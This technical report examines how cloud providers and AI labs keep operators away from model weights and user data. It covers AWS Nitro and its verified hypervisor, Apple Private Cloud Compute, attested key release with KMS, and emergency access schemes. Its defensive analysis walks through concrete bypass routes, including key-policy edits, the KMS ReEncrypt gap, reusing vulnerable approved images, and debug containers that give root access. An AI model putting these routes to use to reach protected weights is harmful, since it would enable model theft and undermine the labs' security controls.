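A guest must be able to release some information to answer requests, though. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues therefore state the property "up to permitted declassification flows", which means it allows specified releases. They also prove an integrity property, that operations on one virtual machine don't affect another's private state.

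### Coverage and assumptions

Mulligan wrote in December 2025 that the engine behaved as specified "for all operations". The accounts from 2026 describe narrower coverage, although the proof had grown by 70,000 lines. Saidi says the proof covers the requests for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues also list guest power management, various utility requests and part of the handling of aborts (the processor's reports of failed memory accesses and similar errors). They plan to extend the proof to PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to guests.

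The missing PCI work matters for AI servers because Nitro Cards and GPUs are PCIe devices, which can often read and write memory without going through the main processor. A mistake in assigning a device to a guest could therefore undermine memory isolation even if every verified operation worked correctly. It is also unclear whether the proofs cover migration, which copies a running guest's memory to another host. Neither Saidi nor Chong and colleagues list it among the verified operations.

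The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. A compiler error could produce a faulty program from verified source code, and a processor flaw could let one guest infer the contents of another's memory. Amazon's engineers separately verified the engine's locks and similar tools for coordinating processor cores, using two other proof systems. For these reasons, Amazon's marketing phrase "mathematical certainty" is too strong, even if the proof is excellent.

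AWS's claim to have the first formally verified cloud hypervisor also needs qualifying, because Columbia Engineering (2021) announced SeKVM, a hypervisor with a security proof, as the first formally verified system for cloud computing. AWS has a better case for its narrower claim to be the first to deploy a formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud.

### Which gaps remain

The Isolation Engine partly fills the largest gap in NCC's software review, but only for Graviton5 hosts. The Graviton5 instances, M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose, whereas companies usually run large AI models on servers with GPUs or other accelerators. Other Nitro hosts still rely on the older hypervisor for isolation, and the proof doesn't cover it.

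The main evidence about the firmware that NCC left out is AWS's earlier formal work on the Nitro Controller's boot code and message handling. The message-handling proof covers only memory safety, so it doesn't show whether the code makes the right decision about a well-formed message from an operator. The rest of the card software has no comparable published proof. The EKS review doesn't cover the EC2 control plane, which is separate from the Kubernetes control plane.

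AWS cites no outside test of the implementation. Independent researchers have had to assume that the hypervisor works correctly. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), an analysis by the security consultancy Trail of Bits of how attackers might target enclaves, includes the hypervisor among the trusted parts: "we must assume it behaves correctly and not maliciously". The Isolation Engine reduces how much of the hypervisor customers have to trust in this way, but for now they must rely mostly on AWS's own statements about the proof.

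That could change, as AWS has published AutoCorrode, the general tools behind the proof, and PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a 2026 tutorial with exercises from the project. Saidi says that AWS also plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. With access to both, a reviewer could have Isabelle recheck all 330,000 lines automatically. It would be harder to judge whether the definitions are right, especially those that determine which observers the proof considers and which releases of information it permits. The reviewer would also need to confirm that AWS's hosts run the verified version.

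## How Apple's Private Cloud Compute excludes its own administrators

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Unlike AWS with Nitro, Apple publishes the software its servers run, so outsiders can check whether it includes a shell. Because Apple both owns the servers and supplies the models, PCC shuts out the model owner's administrators as well as the cloud provider's.

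Each server, which Apple calls a node, contains Apple's own chips and runs a cut-down operating system built from parts of iOS and macOS. These nodes are still in service, although *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that Apple was extending PCC to Google Cloud under the same requirements.

Apple set five requirements for the design:

1. **Stateless computation.** A node uses personal data only to answer the request that contained it, and keeps none of it after sending the reply.
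2. **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical measures enforce the protections, which don't depend on equipment outside the nodes.
3. **No privileged runtime access.** Apple's site reliability staff, the operators who keep the service running, have no interface that gets around the protections, even during an outage.
4. **Non-targetability.** An attacker can't go after a chosen user's data without a broad attack on the whole system.
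5. **Verifiable transparency.** Outside researchers can check the promises and confirm that production nodes run the software they inspected.

The third requirement is Apple's version of no operator access, but it would be much weaker without the others. In many cloud services, for example, the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, also decrypts them. An engineer troubleshooting the load balancer could record thousands of users' requests without accessing the servers that run the model. The second requirement is meant to prevent this.

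### What Apple left out, and what replaced it

PCC nodes have no remote shell, no local shell and no interactive debugger. Nobody can switch on Developer Mode, the setting that lets developers run and debug their own software on Apple's devices, and the nodes lack the usual debugging tools. Apple says its code-signing system would have stopped someone in a shell from loading additional code, but it removed the shell anyway because open-ended access would give an attacker too many ways to undermine the node's protections.

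Apple also left out general-purpose logging. On an ordinary server, a program can write any text to a log, including a user's prompt, and engineers often turn on more detailed logging when something breaks. A PCC node can send out only logs and metrics whose structure Apple has specified in advance and audited. An entry might have fields for an error code and a processing time, but none for free text. Several independent layers of review check that these records don't expose users' data, and a program called splunkloggingd filters the logs before they leave the node.

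This makes the service harder to run. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a commentary from the week of Apple's announcement, noted that Apple was giving up some ability to monitor its servers, and perhaps some reliability. Machine-learning teams might also miss distribution drift, when users' requests stop resembling the model's training data and its answers get worse.

To stop administrators from installing a shell later, Apple requires all code on a node to be in a trust cache, a list of approved programs. Apple signs the list and approves it for that specific node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips, loads the list, and nobody can then add to it while the node is running. If an administrator copied a debugger onto the node, it would not run.

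An attacker might instead try to make an approved program write new instructions into memory and run them. Some programs do this legitimately through just-in-time (JIT) compilation, which turns code into machine instructions while the program runs. PCC nodes don't allow it. This restriction is unusual for an AI server because machine-learning software relies heavily on JIT compilation to speed up slow Python code, as Trail of Bits explains. JAX, the framework beneath Apple's own AXLearn software, uses JIT compilation heavily. Apple wrote new serving software for PCC in Swift, which it can compile in advance.

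The strictest limits seem to take effect partway through start-up. According to Apple's system description for a 2026 audit, a node enters Restricted Execution Mode before it processes users' data. This mode allows only processes covered by a specific policy to run, and it blocks debugging and administrative commands. This suggests that some of those commands are available earlier, when the node has no users' data to expose. Apple's Private Cloud Compute Security Guide also refers to "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities" on its contents page, according to a copy from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published policies. Apple's operators evidently keep some diagnostic tools, even though they have no shell.

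If the design works as Apple describes, it passes the three-part test for no operator access to users' data. Operators have no interactive session, the permitted logs don't include the data, and nobody can load a tool that would open a session or add the data to the logs while it is on the server.

### One request, from phone to node

When an iPhone needs one of Apple's larger models to summarise a long document, it puts together the prompt, the model's name and some settings, and requests suitable nodes from Apple's load balancer. It supplies a single-use credential that proves the request is authorised without identifying the user, and an outside company's relay hides the phone's internet address. The load balancer returns a few nodes that are probably ready. Because it can't identify the user, it can't steer a particular person to a particular node.

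The phone then checks the nodes itself. Each node has a certificate that Apple issues after inspecting the hardware, covering keys tied to the node's Secure Enclave. Each also provides an attestation containing measurements of the software it has started. The phone compares these measurements with the releases in Apple's transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. If Apple's staff started a node with an unlisted version of the software that included a shell, the phone would not send it anything.

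The phone encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key with the public keys of the nodes that passed. The load balancer and the data centre's other equipment handle only ciphertext, so an Apple administrator with full control of the load balancer could delay or drop the request but couldn't read it. Each node's Secure Enclave protects the private keys that open requests, and Apple says it prevents anyone from copying them.

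After decrypting the request, a node first processes it in a separate area of memory, which limits what an attacker can reach by exploiting a bug there with a malformed request. Apple wrote the software that controls inference in Swift, partly because the language prevents many memory errors. The prompt is readable in the node's memory while the model processes it, so its secrecy depends on Apple's administrators having no way to view it.

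The node deletes the request's data after sending the reply. It also regularly discards and replaces the memory areas that handle users' data, in case something remains after deletion. Anything written to the node's data volume becomes unreadable at the next full restart, because the Secure Enclave generates new random encryption keys each time and doesn't save the old ones.

### What outsiders can inspect

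Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build, including the operating system, the applications and readable copies of the start-up firmware. To check whether the nodes have a shell, a researcher can download an image, compare its measurements with the transparency log and look through its programs. AWS's customers can't do this with a Nitro host, and neither could NCC's reviewers.

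Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools the company released later in 2024. The main tool, the Virtual Research Environment, starts a PCC release in a virtual machine on a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Apple adapted the kernel and the boot process for virtualisation, but the programs above them run as they do on a real node. Researchers can send requests to demonstration models and can modify or debug the software. For example, they could put a distinctive phrase in a prompt and search the outgoing logs for it.

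Apple also published the source code of some important components. These include the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that decides whether to trust a node, and splunkloggingd. It offers rewards for flaws, with maximums that depend on the attack:

| What a researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Running arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
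| Reaching a user's request data outside the trust boundary through a remote attack | $250,000 |
| Reaching that data from a privileged network position | $150,000 |
| Running code that the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

*OpenPcc* (2026) proposes an open alternative to Apple's design, which it treats as the state of the art. It contrasts PCC with Google's Private AI Compute, whose promises are hard to verify because Google has published neither the source code nor the compiled programs.

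However, most of what Apple publishes is compiled code, which is slow to analyse. Wondrasek (2026), in *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, mentions a reverse-engineering paper that criticises PCC because outsiders can't reproduce its builds. If so, a researcher who reads a component's source code can't confirm that it compiles to the program on the nodes. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a new version could serve users for weeks before anyone outside the company can examine it.

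Researchers also can't use a virtual machine on a Mac to confirm that the chips in Apple's data centres behave as promised. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post sympathetic to such services, concedes that users can't fully verify any of them today and still have to trust the provider and the hardware manufacturer.

### Objections and a serious flaw

Trail of Bits based its assessment only on Apple's announcement because the code wasn't yet available. It called the design excellent by conventional security standards but was less confident about the parts specific to AI.

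Its most far-reaching objection is that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A phone trusts a node because Apple has certified it, so if Apple certified a rigged machine that reported false measurements, the phone would presumably accept it. Apple's main protection against this is to require members of three separate Apple teams to take part in issuing certificates, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple also publishes regular reports from an outside auditor on the system that prepares and certifies nodes, the most recent covering the period to 30 April 2026. These measures make it harder for a few employees to set up a rigged node secretly, but users still have to trust Apple as a company.

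The logs were another concern. Trail of Bits wrote that outsiders couldn't judge the restrictions on them without knowing which fields Apple allowed. Apple gave researchers much of what they needed to identify those fields by publishing the compiled software and the log filter's source code.

Trail of Bits also expected flaws in Apple's graphics processors, which had seen less use in AI than NVIDIA's. It had recently disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program recover another's AI output from a shared GPU, and Apple's M2 chips were still vulnerable. On PCC, an attacker would first need to run their own program on the same node as the victim's request, which the trust cache is designed to prevent. Non-targetability should help too, because the attacker couldn't tell which node that was.

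The last objection is that training models on PCC would leave some personal data in the weights and break Apple's promise to retain nothing. Apple's account covers only inference, and its commitment to use data solely for the user's request appears to exclude training.

The first well-documented flaw in PCC became known in May 2026. The security company Sentry Security found it in darwin-init, a program that sets up a node during start-up. According to Cyber Security News, darwin-init did not properly check the file paths inside archives, so a malicious archive could place files outside the intended folder. The program ran with root privilege before the node's usual security services had loaded, and the planted files could survive a restart of the node's software.

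In its entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), Apple describes the effect more generally, saying that an attacker in a privileged network position might be able to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 and paid Sentry $150,000, the most it offers for an attack from that position. GCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists a severity of 6.5 out of 10, or medium, though the score came from a third party. According to Wondrasek, nobody has found signs that an attacker used the flaw against users.

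Some of Apple's own network administrators may well have had the privileged position that the attack required. They had no shell, but the mistake in the start-up program might have given them another way in. Wondrasek adds that the attestation covered the installed software but not the configuration files that darwin-init could write. A node could therefore have passed the phone's check with published, correctly signed software and still have behaved differently because of a planted file.

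The case also supports Apple's decision to open PCC to researchers. Sentry used the Virtual Research Environment to find the flaw, which was the kind of coding error that a design review like NCC's would probably miss.

### What Apple promises about its model weights

Apple wrote all five requirements to protect users' data. The confidentiality commitment in its audit description covers only this data, defined as the prompt and any context sent with it. None of the published reward categories mentions stolen weights, although Apple says it will consider rewarding reports of any flaw that significantly affects PCC.

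In its 2024 account, Apple comes closest to discussing the protection of model weights when it says that nodes protect code and "model assets" with the same integrity mechanism as the Signed System Volume, the sealed system disk on a Mac. This mechanism detects changes, so the check should fail if someone altered the weights to make the model behave differently, but it would not stop someone from copying them.

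The Security Guide doesn't appear to promise that model weights will be kept secret. ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, which records the Guide as of August 2026, reproduces the ban on privileged interfaces, again as a protection for users' privacy. The Guide's contents page has no heading about confidential weights, though a chapter could still contain such a promise, most likely one on runtime configuration and the assets that Apple distributes to nodes. Apple gives researchers demonstration models, which suggests that it doesn't want to release the production weights, but a decision not to publish them doesn't technically prevent its staff from taking them.

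Some of the protection for users' data also covers model weights. Apple's administrators can't read a node's memory, so they can't get either prompts or the model from it. Restricted logs would also make it very slow to smuggle out a large file. The rest of the design suits weights less well, because it relies on each user's request being on a node only briefly and on the service spreading requests over many nodes.

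Weights stay on a node for as long as it serves the model. If a restart erases them, the node has to get them again, so Apple must keep a lasting copy. Non-targetability doesn't help much either, since a single node may hold the whole model, or a large part of it if several nodes share the work. The timing of Restricted Execution Mode could also matter, because Apple's description ties it to the arrival of users' data, and a design meant to protect weights would need it in force before the node could read them.

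A user's phone also checks a node before sending it a prompt, and can refuse to send the prompt. The weights seem to lack this safeguard, since Apple's 2024 account describes no similar check before a node receives a model. Whoever manages the stored copy of the weights works outside the nodes, where PCC's restrictions don't apply.

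## Keeping out the model owner's own staff with attestation and key release

If AWS's claims about Nitro hold, AWS operators can't read a laboratory's weights on an instance, but the laboratory's own engineers still can if they have root access to it.

In a conference talk, two AWS employees treat keeping out AWS's staff and keeping out everyone else who might log in as separate problems (Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine transcript). Before AWS launched EC2 instance attestation in September 2025, customers could build an instance without logins, but AWS (2025) acknowledges that they could not verify that a particular running instance had that configuration. Attestation lets them check this, including on instances with GPUs. NCC's 2023 review of Nitro predates the feature and does not cover it.

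### Who each arrangement shuts out

Sometimes the model owner also has to protect the weights from its customers. A customer with very sensitive prompts may want to run the model in its own cloud account instead of sending the prompts elsewhere. The customer's administrators then control the instance that holds the weights.

Three arrangements go further than a standard Nitro instance. An attestable image is a machine image with a hash covering all its contents, so a key service can recognise an instance started from it. A Nitro Enclave is a small, separate virtual machine that takes its processors and memory from a parent instance. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, an enclave has no lasting storage, no interactive access and no network connection except a local channel to the parent, and even root on the parent can't read its memory. A confidential virtual machine uses a processor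 feature, Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, to apply confidential computing to a whole guest.

| Arrangement | Shuts out the cloud provider's staff? | Shuts out the model owner's staff? | Shuts out a customer's staff, if the model runs in the customer's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine | No. Root on the host gives access to the guest's memory. | No, if they can log in to the guest. | No |
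| Nitro instance | Yes, if Nitro works as AWS claims. | No, if they can log in to the instance. | No |
| Nitro instance from an attestable image without logins | Yes, on the same assumption. | Yes, if they can't get the key any other way. | Yes, if the model owner controls the key. |
| Nitro Enclave | Yes, on the same assumption. | Yes, even with root on the parent, if they can't get the key any other way. | Yes, if the model owner controls the key. |
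| Confidential virtual machine on TDX or SEV-SNP | Yes, except through physical attacks and side channels. | Only if the image has no logins and they can't get the key any other way. | Only if the image has no logins and the model owner controls the key. |

Using a confidential virtual machine mainly changes whom the model owner has to trust about the host. On Nitro, AWS's hypervisor isolates the guest and signs the attestation. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the processor does both, so the model owner relies on Intel or AMD instead. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for such a machine lets the platform operator run the firmware, network and storage and switch the machine off, but the operator must never have the readable weights or their keys. None of this determines who can log in to the guest. If the image contains an SSH server, the hardware will still produce a valid attestation, and engineers who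 hold the server's credentials can still get in.

Enclaves are the strictest option on AWS but can't use GPUs, according to Kazuya's transcript. A laboratory with a large model would therefore need an attestable image and further measures to protect the weights on the accelerators.

### From encrypted weights to a released key

An image without logins protects the weights only if they can't become readable on some other machine. Attested key release is meant to ensure this. The model owner stores the weights in encrypted form, and a key service gives out the decryption key only to a machine that can show it started from the approved image. On AWS, where KMS can act as the key service, it works like this:

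1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key. KMS encrypts the data key under a master key that stays inside KMS. Both encrypted items can then go into ordinary cloud storage.
2. The model owner builds an image with no interactive access. AWS also recommends a firewall inside the instance, read-only storage, and access only through authenticated, authorised and logged API calls.
3. A software tool calculates the measurements that an instance should produce when it starts from this image. The model owner writes them into the key policy, the rules that determine who can use the master key and under what conditions.
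4. An instance starts from the image. Its firmware hashes the start-up program, and NitroTPM, the instance's virtual security chip, records the result.
5. A program in the instance generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and requests an attestation. The Nitro Hypervisor signs a document that contains the measurements, the time and the new public key.
6. The instance sends KMS this document and the encrypted data key. KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with the key policy.
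7. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the public key from the document, and sends it back.
8. The instance opens the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights in its own memory and loads the model.

The exchange resembles the one for encrypted EBS volumes, except that KMS also checks what software the instance has started. An engineer who copied an attestation from an approved instance and resent it to KMS would get only ciphertext they couldn't decrypt, because the private key never left that instance.

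In the talk, one of the speakers demonstrated the scheme with a 4-gigabyte copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on an instance with an NVIDIA GPU. His image recipe excluded OpenSSH, EC2 Instance Connect and the Systems Manager agent, all of which can give someone a session on an EC2 instance. He had prepared the slow steps in advance and put the whole application on one instance for simplicity. The demonstration was useful for showing the sequence of steps, but it did not include an attack on the scheme.

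### How one hash covers a whole image

NitroTPM keeps its measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice into a PCR that records the start-up. It can only add another measurement, which the chip combines with the existing value:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ h)

Here h is the hash of the measured item, ‖ joins two values end to end, and SHA-384 is a standard hash function. To reach the approved value, an attacker would have to measure the same items in the same order or break the hash function.

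PCR4 is the most important register because it covers the programs that the firmware runs at start-up. An attestable image has only one such program, a file that contains the Linux kernel, the first start-up software and the kernel's command line (a list of settings). AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that the command line includes a hash of the root file system, which holds the rest of the software. The kernel checks the file system against this hash. Changing any file in the file system changes the hash, which changes the start-up file and therefore PCR4.

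A second register, PCR12, covers any command line passed to the start-up file from outside. Without this check, someone might be able to start the approved kernel with an extra setting that opens a root shell. AWS's example key policy requires exact values for both registers, with all zeros for PCR12.

The model owner can't use attestation to check the earliest start-up code and has to trust AWS for it. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* says that PCR0 and PCR1, which normally measure that code, always hold constant values so that AWS can update it safely.

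### What happens when someone adds a shell

Suppose that an engineer at the laboratory is chasing a crash that occurs only in production. She adds an SSH server to the approved image, rebuilds it and starts an instance. With invented, shortened values, the two images compare as follows:

| | Approved image | Image with SSH server |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the root file system | 51d0… | e83a… |
| PCR4 | 9b27… | 04fc… |
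| PCR12 | 0000… | 0000… |
| PCR4 value in the key policy | 9b27… | 9b27… |
| Response from KMS | Releases the data key | Denies the request |

She can log in to her instance but finds only encrypted weights there. KMS also denies her request if she leaves out the attestation. Nitro Enclaves guard against debugging too. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* says that an enclave started in debug mode reports registers full of zeros, which won't match the measurements of a real image. The laboratory must never add the all-zero value to its key policy, even to make testing easier, because every debug enclave would then match.

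But KMS only compares an image's measurements with the approved ones. It does not check whether the image contains a shell. If the laboratory approved the measurements of the engineer's image, KMS would release the key to that image. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, customers are responsible for configuring the image.

The measurements also record how the instance started, which may differ from its present state. If the engineer found a way to install an SSH server after the instance received the key, PCR4 would still hold the approved value. On an image with a read-only file system, her changes would exist only in memory and disappear at the next restart, so a later attestation wouldn't reveal them either. After start-up, the protection depends on the image having no way to install or run anything new.

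Configuration files that an instance downloads after it starts raise the same problem, as the darwin-init flaw showed on Apple's nodes. An instance can measure these files itself and add the result to a spare register. In the AWS demonstration, the application recorded a hash of the weights in PCR15 so that the customer could confirm which model was running.

### The people who control the key

The engineer has an easier option if she can edit the key policy. She can give herself permission to decrypt, download the encrypted weights to a machine that has a shell, and decrypt them there. The production servers could pass the three-part test for no operator access throughout, because she never touches them. Once she has the data key, she can decrypt the weights even if someone changes the policy back.

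Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this attack being carried out on AWS with a stolen administrator's account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the master key and makes "a simple policy edit". In practice, then, anyone allowed to edit the policy can decrypt the weights, even if the policy is correct.

AWS's *Default key policy* contains a similar warning. Key administrators on the default policy can't decrypt anything directly, but they can change the policy or create grants, which are separate permissions to use the key. Their permissions also contain wildcards, which automatically cover any new KMS operations that match. If access depends on a key's tags, people who manage those tags also have some control over access.

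Adding a rule with an attestation condition to the default policy doesn't close these routes by itself. The default policy lets the account that owns the key authorise its users to perform every operation, including decryption. AWS permits a request if at least one rule allows it and none denies it, so an administrator could still decrypt without attestation under the old rule. AWS suggests narrowing the old rule so that it no longer covers decryption.

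Even that seems to leave a gap, because AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* doesn't list KMS's ReEncrypt operation among those subject to the attestation conditions. ReEncrypt decrypts data inside KMS and encrypts it again under a different key, so an administrator could use it to re-encrypt the weights' data key under a master key of their own and then decrypt it. A safer policy would grant only the few operations that the inference servers need, and only to instances that pass the check. Someone must still be able to edit that policy, though. Removing every administrator may not be final either, because AWS tells customers who have lost control of a key to contact AWS Support to regain access.

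People who approve new software have much the same power. If the policy requires an exact PCR4 value, a person or an automated release system has to edit the policy for every new image. The policy can instead check PCR7, which covers the secure boot settings, including the certificate that start-up programs must match. It can then stay the same between releases, but whoever holds the signing key can produce an image that contains a shell and still passes the check.

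Key release is still better than giving engineers a shell. Far fewer people need to edit a key policy than need to repair servers. Czapiński and Wolafka assumed, for illustration, that each operator had a 0.1% chance of making a serious mistake, which gives a 75% chance of at least one among their 1,400 operators. If only ten people could edit the key policy, and each had the same 0.1% chance, the figure would be about 1%. A policy change is also short and specific, so a second person can review what it will do. The laboratory should treat everyone who can edit the policy as having access to the weights, and require at least two of them for each change.

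### Approved software with a flaw

An attacker may not need to change the software. Suppose the approved inference server has a bug in the code that reads prompts, and a malformed prompt lets an attacker run code inside the instance. The weights are already readable there, and the attestation is still valid because the instance started from the approved image. Leaving out the shell program makes the attack less convenient, but the attacker can load their own code and run it in memory.

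Pattern Labs and Anthropic say such a flaw might be in a large machine-learning library such as PyTorch, for example. They also warn about programs inside the protected environment that connect to outside services, because an attacker who controls the host can pose as one of those services and send malicious replies. NVIDIA likewise says that a confidential virtual machine does not protect against vulnerable inference code or a compromised key-release administrator.

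After fixing the flaw in a new release, the laboratory also has to make the key policy reject the old image. Otherwise, an attacker with permission to start instances can launch the old version, wait for it to receive the key and exploit the known bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". With exact PCR4 values, the laboratory has to delete the old value from the policy. AWS points out that with PCR7, the old image keeps passing until the laboratory creates a new certificate, puts the corresponding value in the policy and updates its images. A large inference fleet can't restart all at once, so during an urgent update the laboratory may have to choose between accepting the flawed image a little longer and losing capacity.

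### What Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend

The two companies published their design in June 2025, and Pattern Labs has since changed its name to Irregular. They recommend using a small program, called a loader, to decrypt the weights in the protected environment and run the model. They treat everything else on the server as untrusted. The loader should work with many models so that it rarely has to change. It should contain no secrets, since an attacker could extract them from its image.

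Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes how the company was adapting this approach to accelerators without full support for confidential computing. Its loader runs in a separate virtual machine and appears to the main inference server as a "virtual accelerator". The main server can send it work but can't read the weights. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. An engineer with root on the main server would have to get a malicious program through that review. Anthropic still relied on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, and it called the work early research.

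The choice of key service matters most for excluding the laboratory's own staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

- **The cloud provider's key service.** This is the most convenient because it can already check attestations. But the cloud provider has physical and network access to the service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that it could bypass the policy.
- **A key service on the model owner's own machine.** This removes the cloud provider's control over the keys. The model owner has to build the service securely and write its own checks on attestations.
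- **A key service inside the protected environment.** The key originates there and never leaves, so no administrator holds it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the second option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems too strong, since somebody at the laboratory has to administer the machine and could change its rules or perhaps copy its keys. The option helps against the cloud provider but does little to keep out the model owner's own staff. An error in an outside key service's checks could also let a false attestation through. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* requires such a service to verify the signature and a chain of certificates that leads back to AWS, and to compare the measurements itself.

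The third option is the most promising against insiders but the hardest to run. Some enclaves have no lasting storage, so the key service might have to stay on permanently and keep its keys in encrypted memory. If every copy stopped, the keys would be lost unless the laboratory had a backup, which somebody would have to guard. The service's software will also need updates, and whoever can approve a new version that receives the old keys could use it to get the weights.

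The third option also matches the strictest published guidance. In 2024, the research organisation RAND defined five security levels for model weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models so dangerous that highly capable states might try to steal them. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, those levels require protection against physical attacks, audited and signed code, and a key generated and stored in the protected environment. Irregular notes that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

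For any of the three options, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. An attacker who edited the policy at night would then have to wait for the service to come back online, which would give the security team time to notice. The laboratory should also restrict access to the encrypted file, because a thief could keep a copy for years and wait for the key to leak.

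The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers the weights only during inference and leaves out training, backups and the links between accelerators. Training on ordinary servers produces a readable copy of the weights outside the protected environment, often in storage that the model owner's staff can reach. Until that copy is destroyed, an engineer with access to the storage can take it without going through the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two remedies but don't design either. The model owner can secure the training servers as well as possible and destroy the readable copy once an encrypted one exists, or train the model inside a protected environment from the start.

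## Emergency access when there is no shell

A laboratory can run its inference servers from an approved image without logins, but the servers will still break, so many companies keep an emergency way in. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on practice at Google, defines a break-glass mechanism as one that bypasses the authorisation system completely to give access in an emergency. In wider use, the term also covers emergency routes that keep some controls, usually approval and logging.

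Logging is a weak control on an open session. Barrett and colleagues point out that a record that someone opened a session doesn't show what they did in it, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade tools that save typed commands. Even a full transcript can be hard to review, because some programs redraw the whole screen and the reviewer has to replay the session to read it.

### What a thief could do with one stolen account

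Nitro hosts have no emergency access route, so AWS's operators can't debug some rare faults in place. If the affected customer asks, AWS works with them to reproduce the fault on separate Nitro hardware kept for debugging. AWS says the lack of emergency access also means it must test more thoroughly before each release. A thief with one AWS operator's account could disrupt some production hosts but couldn't read anything on them. Operators can presumably look inside the debugging hardware, since that is its purpose, so a model owner should use stand-in weights there instead of the real ones.

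AWS's operators diagnose faults in the control plane of EKS, its Kubernetes service, using commands from an approved list. Natesan and Leadbeater (2025), in *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*, found no emergency procedure in the design that bypasses the normal controls. AWS gave them evidence that operators have access only while they belong to an on-call group. A thief with an on-call operator's account could run the approved commands until the operator's group membership expired, and could see information that AWS doesn't count as customers' content, such as tags and access rules.

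This limit depends on the code that checks each command and its arguments. Natesan and Leadbeater did not review that code. If a command for displaying logs accepted any file path, for example, a thief might use it to read a file of passwords. An approved list also helps only with faults that somebody foresaw. Several people must review any change to EKS's commands, so a new command may not be ready before an outage ends.

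Some operating systems come without a shell but let an operator add one. One example is Bottlerocket, AWS's version of Linux for running containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. It also works on instances with GPUs, according to AWS's *Create nodes with optimized Bottlerocket AMIs*. Bottlerocket's *Shell-less Host* says that the system contains neither a shell nor an SSH server, but that an operator can start a shell from a container. On the versions for AWS's container services, a "control container" runs by default and accepts remote connections. From there, one command starts an "admin container", which is off by default and gives root access to the machine.

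In an inference fleet, the model owner's operators would use these containers. A thief with an account that can open the control container could become root in two steps and read the weights. Turning both containers off doesn't fully prevent this, because anyone who can create a suitable pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together) can turn them on again by following Bottlerocket's published instructions.

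Talos Linux, made by Sidero Labs, also has no shell or SSH server, but the company's *How to SSH into Talos Linux* gives a Kubernetes command that opens a terminal with access to the machine's processes. Version 1.13, released in April according to Sidero Labs' *Talos 1.13.0* (2026), added a debugging command to Talos itself. The command starts a privileged container from any image the operator supplies and makes the machine's files available inside it. Sidero Labs' *From image integrity to zero-trust clusters* (2026) calls the command a "break glass entry point" that works even when Kubernetes is down. Operators can use it to run gdb, a debugger that can read a running program's memory. A thief who stole an account that can run this command would have about the same access as on Bottlerocket.

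With these routes open, neither system passes the three-part test for no operator access, because an operator can open a session while the weights are in memory. Attestation may not reveal this access, because the operator starts the debugging container after the start-up measurements are taken. A laboratory using Bottlerocket or Talos for its weights would have to remove these routes from the image and tightly limit who can create containers.

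Google still allows some shell access to its production machines. Google (2024) describes how Zero Touch Prod, the scheme that Czapiński and Wolafka presented in 2019, works in practice. Most staff have no shell on production machines. When a fault isn't in any playbook, they can write their own debugging command and send it through the scheme's approval proxy. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still open a shell if they have a business reason and a second person approves, and Google logs the whole session. One person can open a shell alone only when staff would otherwise be locked out. Google keeps the SSH keys for this offline on tamper-resistant hardware.

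A thief who stole one employee's account at Google could run harmless commands, such as listing resource use, but would need someone else to approve anything risky. Barrett and colleagues describe two ways approval can fail. An engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, and staff usually all have the same kind of workstation, so a thief who breaks into one may be able to break into the approver's too. For the riskiest operations, they suggest a further confirmation on a hardened phone. For sufficiently sensitive services, Google also requires each request to cite an ongoing production emergency. That would stop a thief when there is no emergency, but probably not during one, when approvers are in a hurry.

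The approval service can break as well. Czapiński and Wolafka proposed letting an engineer request to act alone when that happens, with a justification that would probably alert the security team. Under that rule, a thief who could disable the approval service might not need a second account to reach the weights.

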